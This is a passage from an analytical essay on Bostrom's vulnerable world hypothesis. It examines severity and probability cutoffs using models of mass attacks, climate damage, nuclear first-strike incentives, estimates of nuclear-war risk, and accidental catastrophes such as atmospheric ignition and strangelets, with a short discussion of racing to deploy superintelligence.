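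A more serious problem is that the percentage counts only disasters prevented. Suppose 8,000 attackers would each kill 400,000 people, for a total of 3.2 billion. Halving their number would save 1.6 billion lives. But the remaining 1.6 billion deaths would be 20 percent of the world's population, so civilization would still count as devastated by Bostrom's measure. The objection from graded harm applies here, because a policy that saves a fifth of humanity would count as achieving nothing.

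The same arithmetic applies to policing, since catching half of the attackers has the same effect as halving the residual. If the range covers four powers of ten, the police would have to cut the number of attackers a hundredfold, by stopping 99 percent of them, to prevent half of the disasters. This helps to explain why Bostrom wants extremely effective policing and not just somewhat better policing. He has a good case when one attack is enough to devastate civilization, because police who stop half of a thousand plots still let 500 through. But when devastation would take thousands of attacks, even mediocre policing could save an enormous number of people.

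### When one attack is enough

Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, leaves out degrees of harm altogether. Sotos wanted to estimate how long a civilization can survive once many of its members are able to end it, as part of the wider question of why we have found no signs of life elsewhere. His basic model has two quantities. E is the number of people or groups who control a means of ending civilization, and P is the probability that any one of them will use it in a given year. The probability that civilization survives for y years is then

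(1 − P)^(E × y),

and the time by which it has an even chance of having ended is about 0.7/(E × P) years. With 10,000 capable people, each with a one-in-ten-million chance of acting per year, this is about 700 years. There is already a 1 percent chance of the end within ten years.

In this model, the technology never fails, and the first use ends civilization. Sotos also ignores the effects of near misses. The formula doesn't include h, so it can't represent a weapon that kills a tenth of humanity.

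Bio-doom is the variant closest to this model. Bostrom's estimate that civilization would probably fall within a few years implies a fairly high rate of attack. For an even chance of ruin within three years, E × P must be about 0.23, or one successful group about every four years. Such a rate is conceivable, since Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda were active within a few years of each other, but two groups are very little evidence, and neither killed on anything like that scale.

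Sotos also tried to estimate how many people might one day have the necessary skills. He counted about 1.5 million people who had written scientific articles involving genetic techniques over eight years, of whom roughly 180,000 had written five or more. He stresses that far fewer were engineering organisms. If any of these people could release a civilization-ending agent alone, and one in a million would, the chance that at least one attacker exists is about 78 percent for the larger group and 16 percent for the smaller one. When one attack is enough, the harm is all or nothing, but its probability can still be higher or lower.

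When devastation takes thousands of attacks, its probability changes much more abruptly. In the example with 150,000 deaths per attack, it requires 8,000 attackers. If people decide independently, raising the expected number of attackers by less than 4 percent, from about 7,850 to 8,150, raises the probability of devastation from 5 to 95 percent. For a weapon that needs only one attacker, the same change in probability requires the expected number to rise nearly sixtyfold, from 0.05 to 3. The abrupt change depends on knowing the share of willing people almost exactly, which nobody does, and on attackers not inspiring one another, though Bostrom expects they would.

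Sotos built on a 2013 model by J. Cooper in which attacks do only partial harm. The model starts with a population of 10 billion that grows by 2 percent a year. Each person has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing a disease that kills half the population on average. Cooper counted a civilization as extinct when fewer than 4,000 people were left, and found that extinction took 8,000 years on average.

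That seems surprisingly long, since these figures imply about a thousand attacks in the first year. The likely reason is that the number of attackers falls with the population. With about 300,000 people left, an attack would come roughly once every 33 years, which is about how long the population would take to double again. By Bostrom's benchmark, Cooper's civilization would almost certainly be devastated within days, even though a remnant would survive for thousands of years.

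Bostrom's account of Type-1 vulnerabilities includes the partial harm that Sotos leaves out, because an attack of any size can contribute to a vulnerability. But Bostrom still classifies the technology by the total harm.

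## Can many small harms by ordinary people add up to devastation?

A Type-2b vulnerability arises when a great many ordinary people have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the damage adds up to devastation. Bostrom points out that global warming would not be a problem if only a small fraction of the people able to drive cars or cut down a few trees did so. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, one attacker in a million people would be enough, because each could destroy a city. In a Type-2b vulnerability, nobody can do much harm alone, so a large part of the population has to be tempted. Money, status and convenience are common enough motives to tempt that many people.

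Small harms can add up to devastation without any single actor being powerful. Nobody can warm the planet by several degrees with a single action, whereas in a Type-2a vulnerability one actor can devastate civilization that way, for example by launching a nuclear first strike.

### Worse global warming

Bostrom illustrates the type with an imaginary version of climate change because he does not think the real one is bad enough. In his version, "transient climate sensitivity", the medium-term warming that follows from a change such as a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air, is several times larger than it really is. The world would then have been heading for a rise of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. For comparison, the last ice age was only about 6°C colder than the climate before industrialization.

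Warming could have been worse in other ways. Fossil fuels might have been more plentiful and cheaper to extract, and clean energy more expensive and harder to develop. Greenhouse gases might have built up with little visible effect until temperatures rose suddenly. Bostrom adds that geoengineering might also have to be unworkable for warming to threaten civilization, since people could otherwise use it to cool the planet.

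Bostrom admits in a note that a planet much more sensitive to carbon dioxide would probably never have produced a civilization. Carbon dioxide levels were about 4,000 parts per million in the Cambrian period, compared with about 410 when he was writing, and levels that high would presumably have disrupted the evolution of complex life on such a planet.

Bostrom says typical real-world forecasts are for 3 to 4.5°C of warming between 2000 and 2100 without significant action to cut emissions. The latest official projections, from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) in October 2026, are lower. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports that UNEP expects 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries fully keep their latest pledges.

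UNEP measures warming from pre-industrial times, and the world had already warmed by roughly 0.7°C by 2000, so the new projections come to about 2.1 and 1.9°C from Bostrom's starting date. They also include the effect of policies that governments have already adopted, so they do not show that the older forecasts were wrong. UNEP's projection under current policies was 3.1°C in 2024 and up to 2.8°C in 2025, according to PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), though a change of method explains part of the fall. Actual warming is far below 15°C.

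Each person's contribution to global warming is tiny. Five years of emissions at the current level add about 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to the air and raise peak warming by about 0.1°C, according to the UNEP summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Divided among 8 billion people, that is 5 tonnes per person per year, which warms the planet by about 2.5 trillionths of a degree. Someone who gives up driving gets almost none of the benefit despite bearing all the inconvenience.

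### How much would people give up?

Bostrom imagines that almost everyone can take some action that saves them a fraction X of their annual income, but that if half the world's population takes it, the combined damage devastates civilization. If X were zero, few people would take the action. More people would as X grew, and Bostrom thinks a saving of less than 1 percent might tempt half the world.

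To see why, suppose, using invented numbers, that 4 billion people take the action and 1.2 billion people die as a result, so each person who takes it causes 0.3 deaths on average. Someone who earns $20,000 a year and saves 1 percent of it by taking the action gains $200. Their own action has about a 1 in 27 billion chance of killing them, so a purely selfish person would take the money. But when 4 billion people reason this way, everybody faces a 15 percent chance of death, which hardly anyone would accept for $200.

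"Slightly damaging" is a relative term. Even if every person on Earth took the action, each would have to cause 0.15 deaths on average to kill 15 percent of humanity. That much harm is slight compared with 1.2 billion deaths, but most people would think it very serious if they could see the victims.

Bostrom bases his low estimate of X on how little most people give to global charity. He concedes in the same note that people may sacrifice much more to avoid contributing to a global harm than to do good. That could raise X considerably, although people are probably less reluctant to do harm when the victims are strangers and nobody can tell whose action killed them.

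Suppose that a saving of 1 percent is enough to tempt half the world to use a harmful technology, and that a great moral improvement raises this threshold to 2 percent. A technology that saves people half a percent would not devastate civilization even without the improvement, because too few people would use it. One that saves them 5 percent would still cause devastation after the improvement. The improvement prevents devastation only when the saving is between 1 and 2 percent, which Bostrom calls "a relatively narrow band of scenarios".

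The width of the band depends on how common savings of different sizes are. If every saving from 1 to 100 percent of income is equally likely, doubling people's resistance prevents about 1 percent of the disasters. If the savings follow the even logarithmic spread that Bostrom suggests for Type-1 vulnerabilities, doubling resistance prevents about 15 percent. If savings of at least 2 percent are only half as common as savings of at least 1 percent, it prevents half. Bostrom does not say how the savings are distributed. Inventions that save people a little are surely more common than ones that save them a lot, so greater altruism might help more than he suggests.

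He also suggests that if many people became slightly more benevolent, society might become more cooperative and so more willing to support strong governance, even if the change in attitudes was too small to prevent the disaster by itself.

### How governments stopped the damage from CFCs

Another approach is to make the damaging action less profitable. The phase-out of CFCs under the Montreal Protocol is the best example. Each buyer of a refrigerator or a spray can damaged the ozone layer very slightly. But relatively few companies made the chemicals, and industry developed substitutes, so people could go on using refrigerators. The substitutes brought X in the income example close to zero without requiring anyone to become more altruistic.

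Bostrom counts the Montreal Protocol as a success, but says the world's efforts on global warming do not inspire confidence. He also uses CFCs to construct a less far-fetched version of "worse global warming". CFCs trap heat, so he imagines a world where industry had far more use for them, with dramatic but delayed effects on the climate. By the time anyone noticed the warming, industry might have relied on CFCs too heavily to give them up quickly. Since CFCs do not occur naturally in significant quantities, this version avoids the problem of how complex life could have evolved.

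The real treaty worked without a world government or new surveillance powers. Ordinary diplomacy is part of the semi-anarchic default condition, so a cumulative harm that ordinary diplomacy can stop is not a vulnerability. But CFCs were an unusually easy case. Greenhouse gases come from transport, farming, industry and power stations worldwide, and each country is tempted to let the others make the cuts. Over the past decade, according to the UNEP summary that Desdemona Despair reposted, 63 countries reduced their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion. However, solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and cheap clean energy weakens the incentive to burn fossil fuels, much as substitutes weakened the incentive to use CFCs.

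Partial enforcement is also more useful against this type of vulnerability than against easy nukes, where a few bomb-makers who escape can destroy cities. Bostrom notes that dangerous emissions take time to accumulate, so states can hold polluters to account afterwards, and it does not matter much if a few escape.

### Gradual causes and a fixed benchmark

Type-2b, one of the four types in Bostrom's typology, is probably the best evidence that he takes small harms seriously, and not only spectacular weapons. Even the smallest contribution counts toward the total harm, and the people who contribute need not intend any.

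Whether the harms add up to devastation is still a yes-or-no question. In the example with 0.3 deaths per person, if 3.9 billion people take the action, 1.17 billion die and the technology is gray, judged by deaths alone. If 4 billion take it, 1.2 billion die and the technology is black. The person who brings the total to 4 billion does the same damage as each person before them, but changes the classification.

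Deaths beyond the benchmark don't change a technology's classification. If all 8 billion people took the action, the deaths would double to 2.4 billion, but the technology would still be classed as a black ball. The classification also stayed the same when halving the apocalyptic residual saved 1.6 billion lives.

By the same test, real global warming is gray unless its effects reach the benchmark, and they could be terrible without reaching it. Suppose warming kept world output 20 percent below its normal level for 300 years. If output would otherwise have stayed constant, the total loss would equal 60 years of normal output. A 50 percent fall lasting ten years, which is roughly Bostrom's benchmark, would equal a loss of five years of normal output.

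Bostrom could reply that such a long loss is "at least as bad as" his benchmark, and so counts as devastation. But his definition refers to a destructive "event", and he does not say how many years of moderate loss are as bad as a decade of severe loss. Without such a rule, harm that stays below both of his figures is gray, however long it lasts.

Climate policy also has a well-known cutoff, the 1.5°C of warming that governments agreed to try not to exceed in the Paris Agreement. To stay below that limit, the world could emit no more than 130 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2026 onward, according to Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares*. At the current rate of about 40 billion tonnes a year, the world would emit that much in a little over three years. The tonne that takes the world over the limit will do about as much harm as the tonne before it.

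UNEP now considers it inevitable that warming will exceed 1.5°C. In the summary that Desdemona Despair reposted, it writes that going over the limit "does not mark a single uniform state of risk". Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) describes the new aim as keeping the overshoot small and bringing warming back to 1.5°C by the end of the century. In the most favorable scenario, warming peaks at about 1.7 to 1.8°C. UNEP therefore keeps 1.5°C as its limit but also measures how far, and for how long, the world exceeds it. Bostrom has no similar measure for worlds that pass his benchmark or come close to it.

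### Can nature supply the cutoff?

In these examples, damage is assumed to rise smoothly, but sometimes it jumps. A tipping point is a level of pressure at which a system begins a large, self-sustaining change. Xinhua's *UNEP urges sustained action to cap global warming, avert climate breakdown* (2026) lists several that UNEP fears warming could trigger, including the collapse of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Amazon rainforest and the Atlantic currents that carry heat northward. If one more tonne of carbon dioxide can set off a collapse, a defender of Bostrom can say that the line in his definition reflects one that already exists in nature.

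This is a good reply in some cases. Suppose that deaths from warming rise smoothly to 8 percent of the world's people, and that a little more warming then causes a collapse that raises the toll to 20 percent. No amount of warming leads to a toll between 8 and 20 percent, so although Bostrom's exact benchmark is arbitrary, setting it at 10, 15 or 19 percent would make no difference.

The reply works only if the benchmark falls within the jump. If the collapse raises the toll from 2 percent to 6, the technology is gray on both sides of the tipping point. If the collapse raises the toll from 20 percent to 60, the technology is black on both sides, even though the collapse kills another 3.2 billion people.

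Bostrom's "runaway mob" is an example of a Type-2b vulnerability with a natural tipping point. The mob kills everybody it meets who refuses to join. Joining is safer for each person, but every new member makes the mob more dangerous to everyone else. Bostrom suggests that an invention, perhaps a clever economic scheme based on cryptography, could make criminal organizations much easier to expand or more harmful to society. States might then need unprecedented surveillance powers to control them.

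A simple model from the study of epidemics shows where the tipping point lies. Let r be the average number of people each member recruits before the police stop that member. If r is less than 1, a mob that starts with m members eventually recruits enough people to reach a total of

m / (1 − r).

A hundred founders end up with a mob of about 1,000 if r is 0.9, and about 10,000 if r is 0.99. Above 1, the mob keeps growing until it begins to run out of new people to meet. If people meet at random, the share z of the population that it eventually reaches, counting both recruits and victims, is given by

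1 − z = e^(−rz).

With r at 1.01, the mob reaches about 2 percent of the world's people, or 160 million, unless it dies out by chance early on. The change from 10,000 people to 160 million is a real cutoff under any definition, but it is not Bostrom's. For the mob to reach 15 percent of the population, r would have to be about 1.08, and higher still for the mob to kill that many. At 1.04, the mob would reach roughly 600 million people and would still be gray, judged by deaths alone. Only the classification changes abruptly between 1.04 and 1.08.

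Climate damage can rise gradually even when there are tipping points. An ice sheet can pass the point of no return and then take centuries to melt, so the sea rises slowly. Several small tipping points at different temperatures would also together produce a nearly smooth rise in damage. Nobody knows exactly how much warming would trigger each collapse, so people deciding how much to emit face a probability of collapse that rises with every fraction of a degree.

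## Does a mere chance of devastation count?

In Type-1 and Type-2b vulnerabilities, many separate harms can add up to devastation. In Type-2a and Type-0, a single decision or accident is usually enough, and its probability is what varies by degree. A war between nuclear powers might have a 1 percent or a 50 percent chance of breaking out this year. The hypothesis is about devastation that is "extremely likely", but Bostrom leaves those words out of his definitions of Type-2a and Type-0.

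### Safe first strike

By Bostrom's definition, the world has a Type-2a vulnerability when powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and, in the semi-anarchic default condition, "face incentives to use that ability". He notes that a handful of actors able to launch a nuclear attack would be no great worry if only one in a million such actors would choose to. The danger comes from incentives that would move a normal government, such as the fear that somebody else will attack first.

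During the Cold War, each superpower tried to reduce this danger with a second-strike capability, enough protected weapons to retaliate after a surprise attack. Nuclear strategists widely believe that both had a reasonably secure one by the mid-1960s, helped by missile submarines that the other side could not find. The United States also kept bombers in the air around the clock for a while, but this was expensive and made accidents more likely. Hardened silos protected missiles on land, but a side with enough of these missiles might be able to destroy the other's weapons in a first strike.

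In "safe first strike", Bostrom imagines a world where neither side can secure its weapons. Submarines are easy to track. Nuclear weapons are more fragile than in our world, so one explosion destroys others over a much wider area. Missile launches are very hard to detect, so neither side can fire back before the enemy's missiles land. Whoever attacks first utterly destroys the other side. The attacker comes through relatively unharmed, or at least expects to, since war planners at the time largely ignored nuclear winter, the cooling caused by smoke from burning cities.

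A simple model shows how these changes strengthen the incentive to attack. Suppose a government expects to lose S people if the enemy strikes first, and F people if it strikes first itself and the enemy retaliates with whatever is left. It thinks that if it waits, the enemy will attack with probability q. If it cares only about its own losses, it does better to strike when

q > F / S.

With hidden submarines, F might be 90 million and S 100 million, so the government would have to be more than 90 percent sure that an attack was coming. If it could sink the submarines first, F might fall to 10 million, and a probability of just over 10 percent would be enough. Each government also knows that the other is making the same calculation, which makes both more suspicious.

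The ratio F/S can fall gradually. Part of the imaginary world may already have existed, since Bostrom quotes in a note a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who said that for a time the United States knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were, though no attack followed. Bostrom also cites a warning that better sensors, drones and AI now threaten nuclear deterrence, especially for states with small arsenals. Many modest improvements in sensors could therefore make a first strike safe, although none of them would look like a black ball on its own.

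Profit could be an incentive as well as fear. Bostrom suggests that new manufacturing or energy technology could make raw materials more valuable, and so make conquest more profitable. Some scholars believe that wars have become rarer partly because conquest is no longer profitable.

Bostrom also describes a special case of Type-2a in which the harm adds up across several actors. Several regimes might together devastate civilization by killing their own people, if AI police could put down any revolt and robots could replace the workers. If each regime killed half its population, they would reach the benchmark once they together ruled 30 percent of humanity. He thinks such rulers would often have little reason to kill their people, because the AI police would keep them in power regardless.

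### Do today's nuclear arsenals already qualify?

Taken literally, the definition of Type-2a seems to fit the real world. Bostrom writes that the superpowers' arsenals at their peak were "more than enough to devastate civilization", and that the threat of nuclear annihilation is still with us. He also says that the main attraction of a first strike is that it removes the fear of becoming the victim of one. So powerful actors have had both the ability and an incentive, though perhaps a weak one, yet he calls fission a gray ball.

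The easiest way to remove the contradiction is to read "extremely likely" into the definition. The four types are meant to be ways the hypothesis could be true, so each should meet the hypothesis's own standard. Bostrom also introduces Type-2a as a technology that "strongly incentivizes" mass destruction. He offers safe first strike as an imaginary world where the odds of avoiding nuclear war would have been "substantially worse" than they were, which suggests he didn't think the real world already qualified.

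One could also reply that "incentives" means incentives on balance. Every nuclear power has some reason to strike first, and the threat of retaliation gives it a much stronger reason not to. But this balance can change within hours. On almost every day of the year a government would lose by attacking, though it might still attack if its radar seemed to show incoming missiles. So even a reliable deterrent leaves some probability of war, and whether arsenals count as a vulnerability depends on how high that probability is.

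### How likely was nuclear war?

Bostrom reports wide disagreement about how likely nuclear war was during the Cold War. He cites Carl Lundgren's estimate that the chance of avoiding it was below 50 percent, but adds that prominent scholars of international security, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, think the probability of war has always been very low.

Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, considers three ways a nuclear war could have started: an international crisis, a mishap such as a false alarm, and a conventional war that turned nuclear. Because there were no nuclear wars to count, Lundgren uses Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising an initial probability in light of evidence.

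Lundgren's estimate for crises starts with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and one in two, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at 1 percent. Lundgren gave the two opinions equal weight, which yields about 21 percent, then lowered the estimate because no invasion or similar provocation took place, and lowered it again because the other Cold War crises also passed without one. This left a 14 percent risk from all the crises together.

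The estimate for mishaps depends heavily on one incident in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he had no hard evidence. Sunlight had set off the sensors. Lundgren treats this as the only known case in which the Soviet or American system mistook a mishap for an attack, and estimates a 35 percent risk of war from mishaps over the whole Cold War. Without the Petrov incident, the figure would be 15 percent.

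Lundgren combines the three routes in two ways. One method counts only the crises and mishaps that happened, and gives a 44 percent risk of nuclear war. The other adds the risk of a conventional war and allows for there having been more or fewer crises and mishaps. For example, a crisis like Cuba would have been far more dangerous in the late 1970s, when both sides were under pressure to launch their missiles on warning of an attack. This method gives 61 percent, or about 2.1 percent a year. Bostrom's summary fits only the second method, since the first gives the superpowers a 56 percent chance of avoiding nuclear war.

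Neither figure is firm. Lundgren halved or doubled each of the ten main assumptions, and the 61 percent figure fell to 16 percent when every change made war less likely and rose to 95 percent when every change made it more likely.

A nuclear war might also fall short of Bostrom's benchmark for devastating civilization. Lundgren uses 300 million deaths as an example for a war without a nuclear winter and 3 billion for a war with one, or about 8 and 77 percent of the average Cold War population of 3.9 billion. Judged by deaths alone, even a war that was certain to happen would not have met the benchmark unless its smoke also ruined harvests, though the economic collapse might have met it.

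More recent estimates of the risk are much lower. Open Nuclear Network (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate geopolitical predictions, how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5 percent among the experts and 1 percent among the superforecasters, while a sample of the American public said 10 percent. Ten million deaths is less than a hundredth of the toll in Bostrom's benchmark, so the same people would presumably have given lower probabilities for devastation. According to the Belfer Center, the survey also asked how particular political events and policies would change the risk.

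After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the forecasting platform Metaculus asked a team of its professional forecasters about the chance of nuclear escalation. Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022) gives their estimate for a full-scale nuclear war beginning that year as 0.35 percent, which they thought similar to the annual risk during the Cold War. Lundgren's annual figure for the Cold War is six times as high. Over 44 years, an annual risk of 0.35 percent comes to a 14 percent chance of war, compared with 61 percent at Lundgren's rate.

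Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* doubts that anyone can settle such disagreements. Wars between nuclear powers are too rare for anyone to estimate their probability from their frequency, and Bayesian methods only help people revise their own opinions. Kennedy and Bundy had the same information and still reached very different estimates. This makes the true probability hard to know, but classifying a technology only requires knowing which side of the line it is on. None of these estimates makes nuclear war close to extremely likely in the next twenty years or so, though they might over a longer period.

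### Over what period?

The hypothesis has no time limit. Bostrom writes that devastation becomes extremely likely once people have certain capabilities, but not whether he means within a year, a century or ten thousand years. If the chance of devastation is p in any one year and stays the same, the chance that it happens at least once in t years is

1 − (1 − p)^t.

A technology with a 1 percent chance of causing devastation each year has about a 10 percent chance of doing so within a decade, 63 percent within a century and more than 99.99 percent within a thousand years. Lengthening the period from ten years to a thousand therefore changes its classification from gray to black.

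The table applies the formula to the estimates above, on the assumption that the survey's forecasts cover about twenty years and that each annual risk stays constant.

| Estimate | Risk per year | 20 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lundgren, for the Cold War | 2.1% | 35% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| Metaculus, for 2022 | 0.35% | 7% | 30% | 97% |
| Open Nuclear Network, experts | 0.26% | 5% | 23% | 92% |
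| Open Nuclear Network, superforecasters | 0.05% | 1% | 5% | 39% |

These are probabilities of nuclear war or of 10 million deaths, so they overstate the chance of devastation. Even so, the choice of period matters about as much as the choice of forecaster. The risk that superforecasters estimate over a century is the same as the risk that experts estimate over twenty years.

Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who has applied engineering risk analysis to nuclear deterrence, argues that even very rough annual estimates are useful. He would accept a one in 100 million chance per year that deterrence fails, which is about the chance of an asteroid impact that causes extinction. At 1 percent a year, deterrence would more likely than not fail within a child's lifetime. People who disagree about the exact rate may therefore still agree that it is too high.

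Bostrom's idea that vulnerabilities open and close could supply the missing time period. The relevant probability would then be the chance of devastation before the vulnerability closes, if the world stays in its default condition. He seems to think this way himself when he writes in a note that a technology might impose "a significant risk per month" until effective defenses are ready. If people needed ten years to develop defenses against a weapon, the period would be ten years.

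This works less well for nuclear weapons, because Bostrom thinks a defense against them may never be possible. The period would have no end, and any constant risk, however small, would eventually make devastation almost certain. Even at the superforecasters' rate, the chance would pass 99 percent after about 9,000 years. On this reading, fission could already be a black ball, and the hypothesis would be true for an uninteresting reason. Since Bostrom says that humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, he must have a shorter period in mind or expect the risk to fall.

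A falling risk makes a great difference. If the annual chance of devastation starts at 1 percent and shrinks by a fiftieth of its value each year, the total chance over all future time is only about 39 percent. The technology would never become a black ball, even though in its first year it was as dangerous as one whose risk stayed at 1 percent.

Suppose "extremely likely" means at least 95 percent. A technology would then count as black if its annual risk was at least 26 percent over ten years, about 6 percent over fifty years, or about 3 percent over a century. Bio-doom, which Bostrom expects to destroy civilization within a few years, would count as black over almost any period. Technologies like fission are harder to classify because their danger is modest in any one year but lasts.

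### Castle Bravo and the burning atmosphere

Bostrom defines a Type-0 vulnerability as one in which a technology carries a hidden risk, and discovering the technology leads by default to unintended devastation, without any attacker or war. His examples come from physics, because physicists sometimes create conditions that have never existed on Earth.

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, realized that the heat of a nuclear explosion might conceivably set off a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory at Los Alamos, ordered calculations, which indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite. The written report called it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but it also recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The first nuclear test, in July 1945,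 confirmed the prediction.

Another prediction went badly wrong in 1954, when the United States tested a hydrogen bomb containing lithium, in a test called Castle Bravo. Scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. They had assumed that only one of the two main forms of lithium, lithium-6, would take part in the reaction, but lithium-7 contributed even more energy. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

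Bostrom thinks we were lucky that the scientists made their mistake about lithium and not about the atmosphere. In a scenario he calls "Castle Bravissimo", the atmosphere can burn, which is as easy to overlook as the role of lithium-7 was, and all life on Earth ends in 1945.

### A known risk of 1 percent

Bostrom then changes the story. Suppose careful calculations had shown a 1 percent chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and that physicists needed ten more years to find out whether the true chance was zero or one. The leaders of the bomb project would have wanted to wait. But they would also have feared that Germany was building a bomb, and that Hitler would not stop for a 1 percent risk of destroying the world. They might have decided to go ahead. (Hitler may have been more cautious than they feared. According to his armaments minister, Albert Speer, the possibility of a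 runaway reaction may have dampened his enthusiasm for the bomb.)

If the test then destroyed the world, nobody would have intended it, but wartime rivalry would have led people to take the risk. Bostrom therefore says the scenario fits Type-2a, except that the harm is "probabilistic".

The story does not commit Bostrom to counting technologies that really do have only a small chance of causing devastation. He appears to count a 1 percent chance, but that figure reflects only the physicists' uncertainty, since the bomb is either certain to burn the atmosphere or no worse than the real one.

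Bostrom's explanation is harder to fit with the hypothesis. He writes that the devastating harms "here take the form of risk externalities", meaning risks that some people impose on everyone else. Taken literally, this means that exposing the world to a 1 percent risk of devastation is itself a devastating harm. A technology could then be a Type-2a vulnerability even if it would probably never hurt anybody, although the hypothesis requires devastation to be extremely likely.

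A small chance of devastation can become a near certainty if the risk is repeated. Suppose that each nuclear explosion in the open air had an independent 1 percent chance of igniting the atmosphere. The world would have had a 99 percent chance of surviving a single test, but the nuclear powers conducted about 500 atmospheric tests, and the chance of surviving all of them would have been less than 1 percent. The bomb is therefore black even by the exact definition if rivalry leads states to take the same small risk again and again, but not if they take it only once.

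### Bad luck without rivalry

Bostrom separates Type-0 from Type-2a by stipulating that a Type-0 disaster must come from bad luck rather than from a failure to coordinate. The people in charge would have gone ahead even if they had all been cooperating, because they wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the harms. Castle Bravissimo is ambiguous, since it is unclear how much of the blame would belong to the war and how much to the miscalculation.

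His cleaner example is "surprising strangelets", in which a particle physics experiment unexpectedly starts a process that converts ordinary matter into hypothetical "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Physicists have studied the possibility and found the chance negligible, but Bostrom points out that their analysis could contain a hidden flaw, as the Castle Bravo calculations did.

The possibility of a flaw can matter more than the calculated risk. Let p be the chance of disaster if the analysis is correct, q the chance if it is flawed, and e the chance that it is flawed. The total is then

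(1 − e) × p + e × q.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the analysis puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, that one such analysis in a thousand is flawed, and that the chance of disaster is one in a thousand when the analysis is flawed. The total risk is then about one in a million, which is a thousand times the calculated risk but still far too small to make disaster the default outcome. Few people would want anyone to run an experiment with a real 10 percent chance of destroying the planet, but it would not qualify as a Type-0 vulnerability either, because the default outcome would be survival.

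Even the strangelet case is not purely a matter of luck. Bostrom concedes in a note that the people who allocate physics funding may care more about curiosity, and less about safety, than the public that pays for it. Nations may also build accelerators to outdo one another. A disaster can therefore result from any mix of bad luck and rivalry, so the difference between Type-0 and Type-2a is also a matter of degree.

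Bostrom's present-day example of an accepted risk is a race to build superintelligence, in which a leading developer may have to launch its AI before it is safe or lose its lead to somebody more reckless. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that a high risk can be worth taking for the people alive today, even without a race. He compares them to a heart patient considering dangerous surgery, who has a small chance of dying each day that adds up over time. If people have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, launching it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 percent. He still thinks that a short pause before full deployment would often be wise. A leading developer could use its lead to work on safety, though he puts current leads at only a few months. In an accompanying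 note, Bostrom stresses that he left out other important factors and set aside a planned analysis aimed at minimizing existential risk. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent". *Optimal Timing* also suggests a case that fits neither Type-2a nor Type-0. If all of humanity agreed to take a known 20 percent risk and was unlucky, the disaster would not result from rivalry, as Type-2a requires, or from a hidden risk, as Type-0 requires.

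Bostrom remarks in a note that Type-0 could be seen as the limiting case of Type-1. Devastating civilization might take hundreds of attackers in the easy nukes scenario and one group in bio-doom. Surprising strangelets requires no attackers, because responsible people could cause the disaster even after checking a new technology in the ordinary way. Even eliminating the apocalyptic residual would therefore not prevent it.

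Better governance might not help much either. Unlike the other three types, Type-0 is defined without mentioning the semi-anarchic default condition, and Bostrom stipulates that the people in charge would go ahead with the technology even if they were well coordinated. He thinks more caution could help, but only if less careful people did not soon get hold of the same technology. A world government could hold them back, but it would first have to suspect that the technology was dangerous.

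## Where are the cutoffs, and what do they leave out?

The exact version of the vulnerable world hypothesis contains three cutoffs. An event has to be bad enough to count as "devastation", it has to be "extremely likely", and it has to stay that likely unless civilization "sufficiently exits" the semi-anarchic default condition. Severity, probability and governance all vary by degrees, so a tiny change at any one cutoff would make the hypothesis true or false. Bostrom gives figures only for severity.

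### Why 15 percent and 50 percent?

Bostrom sets the severity cutoff well below human extinction because lesser harms could also outweigh reasonable objections to drastic governance. He thinks even people who are highly suspicious of government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region. Similarly, people who value living in a sovereign state might prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust.

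He then compares his figures with twentieth-century disasters. A death toll of 15 percent of the world's population is more than double the combined share killed by the First World War, the 1918 influenza and the Second World War. A 50 percent fall in world GDP is larger than any on record. In the Great Depression, world GDP fell by an estimated 15 percent or less and mostly recovered within a few years, though some models suggest lasting damage to trade.

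These comparisons show that the benchmark lies beyond modern experience, but not that the objections to drastic governance are outweighed at 15 percent rather than at 5 or 30. Bostrom's own illustration suggests a lower figure. A region of 200 million people holds 2.5 percent of humanity, so it would take six such losses to reach the benchmark. If he is right about what people would accept, they would probably accept drastic governance before the sixth.

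In *Line Drawing in the Dark*, the legal scholar Adam Kolber (2021) asks readers to imagine a hundred women lined up by height and decide where the tall ones begin. Nobody can do this sensibly without knowing the purpose of the line, because reaching a high shelf and playing professional basketball call for different cutoffs. Kolber says that people who lack this kind of information draw lines "in the dark". Bostrom states his purpose, so he is not in the dark. But to work out where his line should go, he would have to estimate how bad drastic governance would be, and he says almost nothing about its downsides. His 15 percent is a reasonable stipulation, and he doesn't present it as anything more.

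### The existential-risk version

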